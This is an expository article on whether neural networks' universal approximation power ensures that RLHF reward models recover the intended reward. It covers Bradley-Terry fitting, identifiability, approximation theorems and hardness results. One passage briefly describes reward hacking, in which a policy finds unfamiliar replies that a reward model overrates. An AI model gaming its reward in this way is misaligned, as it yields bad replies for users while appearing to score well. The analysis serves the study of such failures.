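# Does a neural network's expressive power guarantee that training recovers the reward function people intend?

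## Reward models and what it would mean to recover the intended reward

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an AI system's reply and returns a single number, which should be higher for replies that people would like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers fit the reward model to human judgements and then train a language model to produce replies that score highly. This method suits tasks whose goal is easier to recognise than to write down. For example, nobody has a formula for a helpful answer, but most people can pick the more helpful of two answers.

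The intended reward, written $r^*$, is the scoring function that would rank replies as people want them ranked, if such a function exists. The reward model is an attempt to approximate it. The universal approximation theorems guarantee that a large enough neural network can come as close as one likes to almost any function. Whether training a large enough reward model for long enough recovers $r^*$ depends partly on what "recover" means, which in turn depends on how developers make and use these models.

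### From comparisons to a score

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect human preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally optimise the language model against the reward model. OpenAI's InstructGPT set this pattern in 2022. Developers now also train language models in other ways, notably with reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer, and use RLHF for the qualities that no program checks.

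*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), gives an example of preference data from PRISM, a dataset of people's reactions to replies from many language models. The prompt asked whether the model knew who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The person preferred the second answer, which was longer, but we can't tell from the choice alone whether accuracy, caution or length decided it.

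*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, gives the usual reason for asking people to compare replies instead of scoring them: a rater may not know whether a reply deserves 7.3 or 8.1 but still be confident that it is better than the alternative.

Developers usually build the network by taking an existing language model and replacing the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs a single number. The language model turns the prompt $x$ and reply $y$ into a list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$ (8,192 of them for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model), and the new layer takes a weighted sum of them. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a report on training reasoning models, describes a typical case. The developers started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open model with 72 billion parameters, and made one pass through the human comparisons. Longer training gave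 worse results. Lambert says a single pass is common practice because further passes overfit. So "enough training" cannot simply mean more passes over the same comparisons.

### The Bradley-Terry model

People supply choices and the network supplies scores, so something has to connect the two. The standard link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 and which others have since used to rank sports teams. It assumes that the chance of preferring reply $y_1$ to reply $y_2$ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

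$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ is the logistic function. It equals one half when the rewards are equal and climbs towards 1 as the gap grows.

Suppose someone asks a language model why their bread did not rise. Reply A names the likely cause and explains how to test for it, reply B only names the cause, and reply C is friendly but wrong. Let their intended rewards be 2, 1 and 0. The gap between A and B is 1, so people prefer A to B with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.73$, and they prefer B to C with the same probability. The gap between A and C is 2, so they prefer A to C with probability $\sigma(2) \approx 0.88$. Even if $r^*$ exists and the model of how people choose is exactly right, people prefer C to A in about one comparison in eight.

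*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) derives the formula from one set of assumptions about where this randomness comes from. Every reply has a fixed true score. Each annotator perceives that score with a personal bias added and picks the reply that then looks better. The difference between an annotator's biases for the two replies follows a logistic distribution. If that distribution is standard normal instead, the probabilities for gaps of 1 and 2 become 0.84 and 0.98, so the size of a reward gap has meaning only relative to an assumption about noise. The existence of a true score is also assumed.

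Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to make the observed choices as probable as possible. For a comparison in which a person chose $y_w$ and rejected $y_l$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)\big)$$

and developers minimise its average over the dataset. Statisticians will recognise logistic regression on reward differences.

In the bread example, a network that gives A and B equal scores has a loss of 0.69 on every comparison between them. If it scores A higher by 1, its loss is 0.31 when the annotator chose A and 1.31 when the annotator chose B, which averages 0.58 at the true frequencies. Widening the gap to 3 raises the average to 0.86, because each occasional vote for B now adds a much larger loss. The average is lowest at a gap of exactly 1, where the predicted probability matches how often people choose A. Given very many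 votes on each pair, minimising the loss would recover the intended gaps.

Sun, Shen and Ton contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from competing models. Chatbot Arena had more than 1.7 million comparisons among 130 models. In real reward-modelling datasets, a reply typically appears in only one comparison, so $N$ replies come with $N/2$ votes. That is too few to estimate each reply's score separately, so the network has to generalize from some replies to others.

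### Putting the score to use

The simplest use of a finished reward model is best-of-N selection: the language model writes several replies and the system keeps the one with the highest score. The other main use is reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself. In this role the language model is called the policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible reply a probability. Training raises the probability of replies that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting from the policy's starting point $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

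$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Here $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. Zhao derives the exact solution. The best policy multiplies each reply's starting probability by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the policy starts out equally likely to give A, B or C, and $\beta$ is 1, training on the intended rewards ends with probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. The average intended reward rises from 1.00 to 1.58.

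### Four meanings of "recover"

A claim that training recovers the intended reward could mean at least four things, which are not equivalent even when there are only three replies. The table gives four possible reward models for the bread question. Its last column shows the average intended reward of the policy each model produces under the penalised training just described, with the same even start and $\beta = 1$.

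| Learned scores for A, B, C | Same function as $r^*$ | Same up to a constant | Same ranking | Intended reward of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | yes | yes | yes | 1.58 |
| 7, 6, 5 | no | yes | yes | 1.58 |
| 0.2, 0.1, 0 | no | no | yes | 1.07 |
| 2, 0, 0 | no | no | no (B and C tie) | 1.68 |

**Exact recovery** means that the network outputs $r^*(x,y)$ itself. Comparisons between replies to the same prompt cannot guarantee this. Zhao proves that adding any amount $c(x)$ to every score for a prompt leaves the differences between scores, and hence the preference probabilities, unchanged. For example, scores of 7, 6 and 5 fit the comparisons exactly as well as 2, 1 and 0.

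Training with the Bradley-Terry loss on comparisons between replies to the same prompt can recover the reward function at most up to a constant for each prompt. This is enough for training a policy, because the policy chooses among replies to one prompt at a time, so a constant that all of them share cancels out. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) generalizes this observation into a test. Let $f(R)$ be the data that a reward function $R$ would generate in unlimited quantity, and let $g(R)$ be whatever someone wants to compute from $R$, such as an optimal policy. The data suffice for that purpose if any two reward functions with the same $f$ also have the same $g$. Whether a reward counts as recovered therefore depends on what it is for.

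**The same ranking on replies like those in the data.** Developers mostly check whether the reward model ranks replies correctly. They set aside some comparisons and count how often the model scores the preferred reply higher, a measure called ranking accuracy. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model needs only the right order, since its job is to pick out the good reply. They are right for best-of-N selection, because any rescaling that preserves the order leaves the same reply on top. In penalised reinforcement learning, the sizes of the gaps between scores matter too. Scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 have the right order, but they are so small relative to the penalty that the policy barely changes. A developer could fix this case by lowering $\beta$ to 0.1, but no choice of $\beta$ fixes a reward model that widens some gaps and narrows others. A correct ranking on replies like those in the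 data also may not extend to unfamiliar ones. During training, the policy may find unfamiliar replies that score well but are bad, a failure known as reward hacking.

Recovering the intended reward can also mean getting **a policy that does well by the intended reward**, which is what people wanted in the first place. Surprisingly, a less accurate reward model can produce a better policy by this measure. The reward model in the last row of the table mistakenly scores a mediocre reply as low as a wrong one, yet its policy earns more intended reward than the policy trained on $r^*$. This is partly because the penalty limits how far the policy can move, and with B scored low, that limited movement goes toward A.

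Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, found a different mechanism, which needs no penalty. They studied policy gradient methods, the usual algorithms for this training. These methods push up a reply's probability in proportion to both how far its score exceeds the policy's current average and how often the policy already produces it. Suppose the policy starts at 1% for A, 39% for B and 60% for C, so its average intended reward is 0.41. In the simplest version of their setting, where each reply has its own adjustable parameter, the initial push on A is $0.01 \times (2 - 0.41) \approx 0.016$. The push on B is $0.39 \times (1 - 0.41) \approx 0.23$, about 14 times stronger. A policy trained on the correct scores therefore improves quickly by moving from C to B and then lingers there. If the reward model scores B at 0, B gets no such push and the policy reaches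 A much sooner.

Shang and colleagues prove that a mediocre reply can delay training for an arbitrarily long time in a simplified case with one prompt, a simple class of policies and exact gradients. They also ran tests on real language models, weighting ranking errors by the harm their theory predicts. The weighted measures usually tracked the trained model's quality better than plain ranking accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak. A reward model's distance from $r^*$ therefore cannot, on its own, determine how good the resulting policy will be, though this doesn't make errors desirable in general.

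### The inference and what it needs

The argument under examination is that enough training will find the intended reward, because that reward is a function and a neural network can represent any function.

Few researchers would say outright that a network's expressive power guarantees that training recovers the intended reward. The nearest published statement is in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, a 2018 research agenda by Leike, Krueger and colleagues, written largely at DeepMind. They assume that, with enough model capacity and the right training algorithm, developers can extract a user's intentions from data with sufficiently high accuracy. In support, they offer what they call an existence proof. It starts from the set of all histories (complete records of what an agent observed and did) that count as aligned behaviour. If the set is not empty, there is a reward function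 whose best policy stays within it, such as one that gives a reward every few steps if and only if the history so far belongs to the set.

That is a sound argument that such a reward function exists, and Leike and colleagues claim no more for it. They then ask whether the reward model can represent the function, learn it from a reasonable amount of data and generalise correctly, and whether the agent's behaviour comes out close enough to the aligned set. Also, nobody could write down the example reward without already knowing which histories are aligned.

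Elsewhere, the agenda remarks that unlimited data from the right distribution, together with enough capacity, would yield the correct reward function, in the extreme case through a lookup table. The lookup table shows how expressive power differs from learning. With one cell per reply, it can represent any reward function on a finite set of replies, but filling in one cell gives no information about the others. It needs three cells for the bread question, and about $10^{470}$ cells per prompt for all replies of 100 tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000. If a neural network does better, it is because of how it generalises, since the table can already represent every reward function on those replies. When the data are comparisons, even a full table would hold $r^*$ only up to a constant for each prompt, and only if the votes reflected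 $r^*$.

Five conditions must hold before we can infer from a network's expressive power that training will recover the intended reward and that a well-behaved policy will follow. Representability and finite data are concerns when fitting any neural network. The other conditions arise because the data are human preferences and because a policy then optimises the learned reward.

1. The intended reward exists as a single function of prompt and reply, and some setting of the network's weights computes it or comes close.
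2. The training procedure finds such a setting from an amount of data and computation that developers can afford.
3. The comparisons determine the function, so that no rival with different consequences for the policy would fit unlimited data equally well.
4. The labels reflect the intended reward, rather than haste, error or a liking for something else.
5. The learned reward stays accurate enough on the replies that a policy produces once it is trying to score highly.

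## What the universal approximation theorems prove

The argument first requires a network that can represent the intended reward. The universal approximation theorems address only this requirement, which was in real doubt before they were proved. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that networks with no layer between input and output can represent only a narrow range of functions. For example, suppose a good reply is either casual with a joke or formal without one, and such a network scores replies by the weighted sum $a \cdot \text{casual} + b \cdot \text{joke} + c$, where each feature is 0 or 1. The scores of the two good combinations add up to $a + b + 2c$, and so do the scores of the two bad ones, so no choice of weights can put both good combinations above both bad ones.

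A hidden layer, a layer of units between input and output, removes this limit. By the late 1980s, networks with hidden layers were doing well on many tasks. In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) asked whether these successes reflected a general capability or were "merely flukes".

### The theorems and their conditions

A network with one hidden layer computes

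$$G(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \alpha_j\, \sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j)$$

The input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers. Each of the $N$ hidden units takes a weighted sum of them, adds a threshold $b_j$ and applies a fixed activation function $\sigma$. The output layer multiplies each result by a weight $\alpha_j$ and adds them up.

In *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, Cybenko (1989) let $\sigma$ be any continuous function that tends to 0 as its input goes to $-\infty$ and to 1 as its input goes to $+\infty$, such as the logistic function. He proved that for every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube $[0,1]^n$ and every tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$, there is a network with some number of units $N$ and some choice of weights whose output $G(x)$ satisfies $|G(x) - f(x)| < \varepsilon$ at every point $x$ of the cube.

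The theorems start with a target function and a tolerance, and then establish that some network approximates the target within that tolerance. The network's size can depend on both, and Cybenko places no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. Developers, by contrast, choose a network first and then train it towards a target that they can't inspect.

A continuous function has no jumps, so small enough changes in the input change the output as little as one likes. The cube matters because it is compact, which for sets in ordinary space means bounded and including its edges. The theorem does not limit the approximation error outside such a set. For example, any finite sum of Cybenko's units stays between two fixed bounds, so no such network can stay within 0.1 of $f(x) = x$ on the whole number line.

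Cybenko's proof works by contradiction and shows that good network weights exist without finding any. If networks could not get close to some continuous function, then by standard results in functional analysis, the points of the cube could be assigned positive and negative weights, not all zero, so that every possible hidden unit averages to zero. But a hidden unit with very large network weights is almost a step function, equal to 1 on one side of a flat cut and 0 on the other. The weights assigned to the points would therefore have to total zero over every region on one side of a flat cut, and Cybenko shows that this happens only if they are all zero.

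In *Multilayer Feedforward Networks With a Nonpolynomial Activation Function Can Approximate Any Function*, Leshno, Lin and colleagues (1993) proved that, under mild regularity conditions on the activation function $\sigma$, networks with one hidden layer can approximate every continuous function on every compact set if and only if $\sigma$ is not a polynomial. Polynomials fail because adding units doesn't raise the degree of the network's output. If $\sigma(t) = t^2$, for example, the output is a polynomial of degree at most 2, however many units the network has.

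For the other direction, suppose that $\sigma$ is smooth and the input is a single number. Two units with nearly equal weights can compute

$$\frac{\sigma((w+h)x + b) - \sigma(wx + b)}{h}$$

which approaches $x\,\sigma'(wx+b)$ as $h$ shrinks. Setting $w = 0$ leaves a constant times $x$. Repeating the trick with more units gives $x^2$, $x^3$ and every higher power, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on an interval. The trick needs $\sigma$ to have nonzero derivatives of every order, which a polynomial lacks. It also divides by a tiny $h$, so it uses enormous output weights.

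Deeper networks need a weaker condition on the activation function, because stacking layers that square their inputs produces fourth and eighth powers. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) proves that, for a broad class of networks of any depth, any activation function whose graph is not a straight line is enough. None of these theorems involves training, and Leshno and colleagues say that their paper "does not concern learning".

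### Building a network by hand

Some proofs construct the network. The lecture notes *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) give the simplest one, which approximates a function of one variable by a staircase. Suppose the target is defined between 0 and 1, its slope never exceeds 10, and the tolerance is 0.1. If the interval is divided into 100 pieces of width 0.01, the target changes by at most 0.1 within each piece, so a network that outputs the target's value at the left end of the piece is never off by more than 0.1.

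Each hidden unit is a switch that outputs 0 before its cut and 1 from the cut onwards. If the target equals 0.30 at 0, 0.38 at 0.01 and 0.33 at 0.02, the first unit contributes 0.30, the second adds 0.08 and the third subtracts 0.05. In general, a target with slope at most $M$ needs about $M/\varepsilon$ units.

The output weights come from the target function's values at 100 points. To build a reward model this way, someone would have to supply the intended reward of each reply, which developers don't have.

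The number of cells rises steeply with the number of inputs. With 10 inputs, the same grid has 100 pieces along each axis and $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ cells. The last layer of the reward model described earlier receives 8,192 numbers, for which the grid would have $10^{16,384}$ cells. Sutherland describes a network that checks which cell the input is in and outputs a stored value, with a number of units that grows in proportion to the number of cells. For some continuous functions, no construction can avoid exponential growth. Cybenko strongly suspected that the overwhelming majority of approximation problems would require "astronomical numbers of terms".

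### When the cost stays manageable

Fortunately, the functions that people care about may be much easier than the worst case. Barron (1993), in *Universal Approximation Bounds for Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, identified a large class of functions for which the number of inputs does not appear in the exponent. Write the target as a combination of waves of different frequencies $\omega$, and let $\hat f(\omega)$ be the amount of each wave. Barron measures how much the function oscillates by

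$$C_f = \int |\omega|\,|\hat f(\omega)|\, d\omega$$

If $C_f$ is finite, then for every $N$ some network with $N$ hidden units has an average squared error of at most $(2 r C_f)^2 / N$ on the ball of radius $r$. This holds for any probability distribution of inputs on the ball.

For the bell-shaped function $e^{-|x|^2/2}$ of $d$ inputs, $C_f$ is at most $\sqrt{d}$. With 10 inputs and a radius of 3, 36,000 units are enough for a typical error of 0.1, far fewer than the staircase's $10^{20}$ cells. The comparison slightly favors Barron's bound, which limits only the average error, while the staircase limits the error everywhere.

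The advantage comes from adjusting the hidden units to fit the target. Barron also proved a lower bound on the worst-case squared error of methods that fix their building blocks in advance and adjust only the output weights. This bound shrinks like $N^{-2/d}$. With 10 inputs, reducing it a hundredfold takes 10 billion times as many terms, whereas Barron's bound for networks falls a hundredfold with 100 times as many units.

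However, $C_f$ can itself grow exponentially with the number of inputs. Nobody can calculate it for the intended reward, because that requires already knowing the reward function. Barron also pointed out that a small network may be hard to find, and in 1993 no known algorithm was proven to find one in time polynomial in the number of inputs.

Adding layers can further reduce the number of units a network needs. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, reviews a theorem by Guido Montúfar about networks of rectified linear units, which output their input when it is positive and 0 otherwise. These networks compute functions made of straight pieces. With a single input, three layers of 10 units can produce at least 1,100 pieces, while one layer of 30 units can produce at most 31. The deep network has far too few weights to place all those pieces freely,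 but it can represent some highly repetitive functions with many fewer units than a single layer would need.

A target function can also need only a small network because a short computation produces it. *Algorithmic Foundations of Deep Learning* shows how to convert a circuit of elementary operations into a network whose size follows from the size of the circuit. Sutherland cites a similar, older result that if a program computes a yes-or-no function of binary inputs in at most $T$ steps, some network of size proportional to $T^2$ also computes it.

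The running time of a program that computes a reward is probably a better guide than the size of a grid to how large a network must be to represent that reward. People judge replies in minutes, which suggests that a network of feasible size could make similar judgements, although such quick judgements may not match the intended reward.

### Jumps and rare inputs

Rewards for text may not be continuous in any useful sense. Inserting "not" into a medical answer barely changes the text but can make a good answer dangerous. Hornik and colleagues covered such cases by extending the theorem to measurable functions, which can have jumps and include virtually every function that comes up in applications.

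The extension relies on a weaker notion of closeness. Given a probability distribution $\mu$ over inputs, two functions are within $\varepsilon$ of each other if the probability that they differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is less than $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the network must be accurate to within 0.01 on at least 99% of inputs, but its errors on the rest can be any size. Cybenko proved a similar result for classifiers, and noted that it makes the total volume of misclassified points small but doesn't guarantee where they lie.

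This matters for rewards because selecting for high scores also favors errors that raise the score. Suppose a reward model is accurate except on one reply in 10,000, to which it gives an absurdly high score. A user who reads one reply will almost never see the error. A system that writes 10,000 replies and keeps the one with the highest score will pick an overrated reply about 63% of the time.

The theorem holds for every distribution $\mu$, including the distribution of replies that a trained policy produces. But the network can depend on $\mu$, so a network that is close to the target function under one distribution may be far from it under another.

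### Exact scores for finitely many texts

Hornik and colleagues proved a stronger result for finite sets, such as the set of all texts up to a given length. For any $n$ distinct points and any values at those points, some network with $n$ hidden units reproduces the values exactly.

The proof reuses the staircase construction. Choose a direction along which no two points share the same position, and sort the points along it. Give each point a unit that switches on at that point and stays on, with an output weight equal to the change in value from the previous point, starting from 0. In the bread example, if the sorted order is B, C, A, the intended rewards in that order are 1, 0 and 2, so the output weights are 1, −1 and 2.

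So if the intended reward exists, some network computes it exactly on all texts up to a given length, as long as each text maps to a different input point. This construction needs one unit per text, so it is the lookup table from the previous section written as a network.

The proviso about different points matters in practice because a reward model's last layer receives only the list of numbers $\phi(x,y)$ that the language model produces. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that two replies with the same list must get the same reward. It also shows that even a perfect encoding cannot help when no single score fits the pooled preferences of several people.

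The theorem also applies to the training data. A dataset of 100,000 comparisons contains at most 200,000 replies, so a network with 200,000 hidden units can give them any scores. If each reply appears in only one comparison, the network can rank every chosen reply above the rejected one even if the annotators chose at random. A perfect fit to the comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a network of this size has learned what people want.

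### The negated reward

Researchers have long cited these theorems when they use neural networks as reward functions. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015), which is about inferring a reward from demonstrated behaviour, cites Hornik and colleagues for the claim that a large enough network is a universal approximator. This is a sound reason to choose a network over a simpler model that might not be able to express the reward. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites Cybenko's theorem for a similar purpose, and adds that the theorem does not guarantee that gradient-based training will easily find the function.

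The theorem gives no reason to expect the intended reward $r^*$ rather than its exact opposite, $-r^*$, which ranks the worst replies highest. If a network stays within $\varepsilon$ of $r^*$, reversing the sign of every output weight gives a network that stays within $\varepsilon$ of $-r^*$. In the bread example, the output weights become −1, 1 and −2. Both networks have the same number of units and weights of the same magnitude, and Barron's $C_f$ is the same for both functions, so the intended reward doesn't need a smaller network or smaller weights than its opposite.

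The intended and negated rewards are easy to distinguish using data. On votes between A and B, the intended rewards have an average loss of 0.58 and the negated rewards 1.04, so training will move away from the negated reward. But a function that equals $r^*$ on every reply in the dataset and $-r^*$ on every other reply fits the data just as well as $r^*$ does, and some network computes it exactly too. If training avoids this function, it must be because of the architecture, the starting point or the training method.

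Other kinds of models are also universal approximators. Sutherland remarks that decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of simple tests to it, can approximate any continuous function too, though people rarely cite this as a reason to expect them to perform very well.

### What could still go wrong

Hornik and colleagues concluded that, since a good network always exists, any lack of success in applications must come from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relationship between input and target.

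The last cause is less damaging than it sounds. Fischer, following White's 1989 work, explains that when the same input can have different labels, the function to be learned is the average label for each input. Annotators who disagree about a pair of replies therefore still provide a well-defined target, which is the proportion who prefer each reply.

However, the list assumes that every training input comes with a target, and that the target is, at least on average, the value of the function people want. This is reasonable when predicting tomorrow's temperature from today's measurements. In reward modelling, nobody observes $r^*(x,y)$, and annotators' average preferences may reflect something other than the intended reward. If annotators consistently favour longer replies and the network learns to score them higher, the reward model is wrong even though learning was adequate, the network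 was large enough and the relationship was deterministic.

Under that assumption, Hornik and colleagues come close to claiming that enough training finds the right function. They point to a statistical technique, the method of sieves, in which the network grows with the amount of data. A network of fixed size may be too small to represent the target, while one that grows too quickly will overfit. White had shown that at suitable rates of growth the estimates are consistent, meaning they converge on the target as the number of examples increases.

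In *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, Barron bounds the average squared error of a network fitted to $m$ labelled examples with $d$ inputs. The bound is best with about $C_f\sqrt{m/(d \log m)}$ hidden units, when it is proportional to $C_f\sqrt{(d/m)\log m}$. For 10 inputs, increasing the number of examples from a million to 100 million raises the number of units about ninefold and cuts the bound to about a ninth. These results go well beyond proving that a good approximation exists, but they require labels for the target function and a procedure that finds a well-fitting network of each size. They also measure error on inputs like those in the data.

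### The limits of the existence point

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) argue in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. In reply to people who cite universal approximation against them, they accept that representational capacity is not the bottleneck, but object that the theorem does not show that training on finite data will find the right weights. They also object that it covers only fixed functions on compact sets and assumes a stable target function.

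The first objection is correct, and people who aren't critics of neural networks make it too. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that the existence of an excellent approximator does not show that gradient descent will find it. Berzal likewise concludes that approximation theorems guarantee nothing about efficiency, training or generalization.

The objection shows that a network's ability to represent a function doesn't mean training will produce it, but it doesn't show that training will fail. The same objection applies to image recognition and machine translation, where gradient descent has found very good networks even though the theorem doesn't guarantee that it would. Landgrebe and Smith's case for impossibility therefore rests on a separate claim, that human behaviour and its surroundings keep changing in ways that no sample of past data can capture. If they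 are right that the data will always differ from the conditions of use, low training error doesn't guarantee good performance, but this still doesn't prove that the network will fail.

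## Finding a representable function from finite data

Even if some network computes the intended reward, training still has to find its weights, and it can fail for two reasons. There may be too little data to distinguish the right function from others that fit equally well, so the algorithm can only pick one at random or rely on assumptions. Or the data may determine the function, but the algorithm still fails to find it. More data solves the first problem but may not help with the second. Both problems can arise for any function, so most of the examples below use correct labels and don't involve human preferences.

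### Too little data

Suppose we describe every reply with 20 yes/no features, such as whether it cites a source or contains a joke. There are $2^{20} = 1,048,576$ possible combinations of features. A rule labels each combination good or bad, so there are $2^{1,048,576}$ possible rules, and a large enough network can represent any of them.

Now suppose developers collect correct labels for 100,000 different combinations. The other 948,576 have no labels, so $2^{948,576}$ rules still fit the data. For any unlabelled combination, exactly half of these rules label it good, because the rules come in pairs that differ only on that combination. Without some further assumption, the 100,000 labels give no information about it.

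This is a simple case of the no-free-lunch theorem. Averaged over all possible rules, every learning method gets exactly half of the unseen combinations right, the same as tossing a coin. A method that memorises its 100,000 labels scores about 55% over all the combinations.

Sutherland gives a more general version. A class of universal approximators can fit any labels, so it isn't learnable in the standard sense, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, at least when the labels are yes or no. PAC learning requires that a single number of examples be enough for every target and every distribution of inputs. The flexibility that guarantees a good network exists therefore rules out a PAC guarantee of finding it.

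White's convergence result still holds, but the number of examples needed depends on the target, and no single number is enough for every target.

Learning from fewer examples requires an assumption about the target. Suppose developers know that the label depends on at most two of the 20 features. There are 190 pairs of features and 16 rules for each pair, so at most 3,040 rules are possible. Any two different rules together involve at most four features, so they disagree on at least one in 16 combinations of feature values. About 200 random labels are then enough to eliminate every wrong rule with 99% probability. The assumption reduces the number of labels needed from more than a million to about 200 without changing the network's expressive power.

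The theorem averages over all possible rules equally, and nearly all of them look like random noise. People's preferences are surely more regular. The theorem shows only that learning depends on some assumption, which may well be true. The error bounds for reward models rest on explicit assumptions, while practical training relies heavily on the tendency of the network and the algorithm to pick some functions that fit the data over others.

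### Fitting even one unit can be hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for a large family of other problems, including many in scheduling and routing. "Fast" means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Nobody has found a fast algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most experts believe that none exists.

Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) proved in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that it is NP-hard in general to find the weights that give a single rectified linear unit (ReLU) the smallest squared error on a set of training examples. They proved this by encoding another hard problem as training data.

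Suppose a company wants the smallest team whose members between them speak every language on a list. Give the unit one weight for each employee, and add two kinds of training example:

- For each language, the unit outputs $\max(0,\ 1 + \text{the sum of its speakers' weights})$ and the target is 0. The unit fits this example if those weights add up to −1 or less.
- For each employee with weight $w$, the unit outputs $\max(0,\ \gamma + w)$ and the target is $\gamma$, a small positive number. The unit fits this example if $w = 0$. If $w$ is $-\gamma$ or lower, the squared error is $\gamma^2$, however low the weight goes.

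If the language examples appear often enough, the best-fitting unit gives negative weights only to the members of the smallest team that covers every language. A fast method for fitting one ReLU would therefore solve every problem of this kind.

When a single ReLU fits the data perfectly, finding it is easy. Goel and colleagues show that with two or more ReLUs, the problem is NP-hard even when a perfect fit exists. Expressive power can therefore guarantee that a zero-error network exists without making it easy to find. In *Optimality and NP-Hardness of Transformers in Learning Markovian Dynamical Functions* (2025), Ding, Lu and colleagues prove a related result for a very simple version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. They derive the best solution to a sequence-prediction task in an enlarged parameter space, and show that recovering transformer weights that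 realise it is NP-hard in general.

An approximate fit can take much less computation than an exact one. For a single ReLU with bounded weights and labels, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues comes within $\varepsilon$ of the smallest possible average error. Its running time is polynomial in the amount of data but scales like $2^{O(1/\varepsilon^2)}$, so halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the exponent. Under an assumption about a hard graph problem, no algorithm that works for every $\varepsilon$ can do substantially better.

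These are worst-case results, and Goel and colleagues describe the datasets behind them as "pathological". The results also concern networks with far fewer units than data points. When units outnumber data points, polynomial-time algorithms can fit the data with zero error, as in the earlier construction with one unit per text. Developers can therefore make the search easier by using a larger network. But a perfect fit is then weak evidence that the network will score unseen replies correctly, so the shortage of data becomes the main problem again.

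### Why gradients miss a hidden parity

Developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. Parity is the classic example of a function that is hard to find by gradient descent. The earlier rule that a good reply is either casual with a joke or formal without one is a parity of two features, a casual tone and a joke, since a good reply has an even number of them. In the general problem, the label depends on whether an input has an even or odd number of the features in a hidden subset of $d$ features.

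Very few examples are enough to identify the subset. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so each random example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong subsets. With 20 features there are about a million subsets, and after 30 examples the expected number of wrong subsets left is about 0.001. A computer can then find the correct subset almost instantly by solving linear equations in which 1 + 1 = 0.

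In *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017) trained networks on random parities. Each network had one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLUs, enough to represent every parity of $d$ features. Accuracy after a fixed number of training steps fell as $d$ grew, and at around 30 features the networks did no better than chance.

To see why, let $p_w(x)$ be the network's output and $h(x)$ the target, which is 1 or −1. With squared loss, the gradient averaged over all inputs is

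$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[p_w(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x\big[h(x)\,\nabla p_w(x)\big]$$

where $\nabla p_w(x)$ describes how the output responds to small changes in the weights. The first term is the same for every target, so all the information about the hidden subset is in the second, which measures the correlation between the target and that response.

Different parities are uncorrelated with each other, so they behave like perpendicular directions in space. A vector's squared length is the sum of its squared components along perpendicular directions, so the vector can't have a large component along all of them. In the same way, the squared correlations with all $2^d$ parities add up to at most $G^2$, the average squared size of $\nabla p_w(x)$. For a randomly chosen parity, the average is therefore at most

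$$\frac{G^2}{2^d}$$

With 30 features, the part of the gradient that depends on the target is typically at most $G/32,768$. Developers estimate gradients from samples, and distinguishing this part from sampling noise would take roughly a billion examples, although about 40 are enough to determine the target. With 100 features, this part is about $G/10^{15}$, which is smaller than the rounding error in the arithmetic developers normally use to train networks. The bound holds for every architecture, so using a deeper or wider network doesn't solve the problem.

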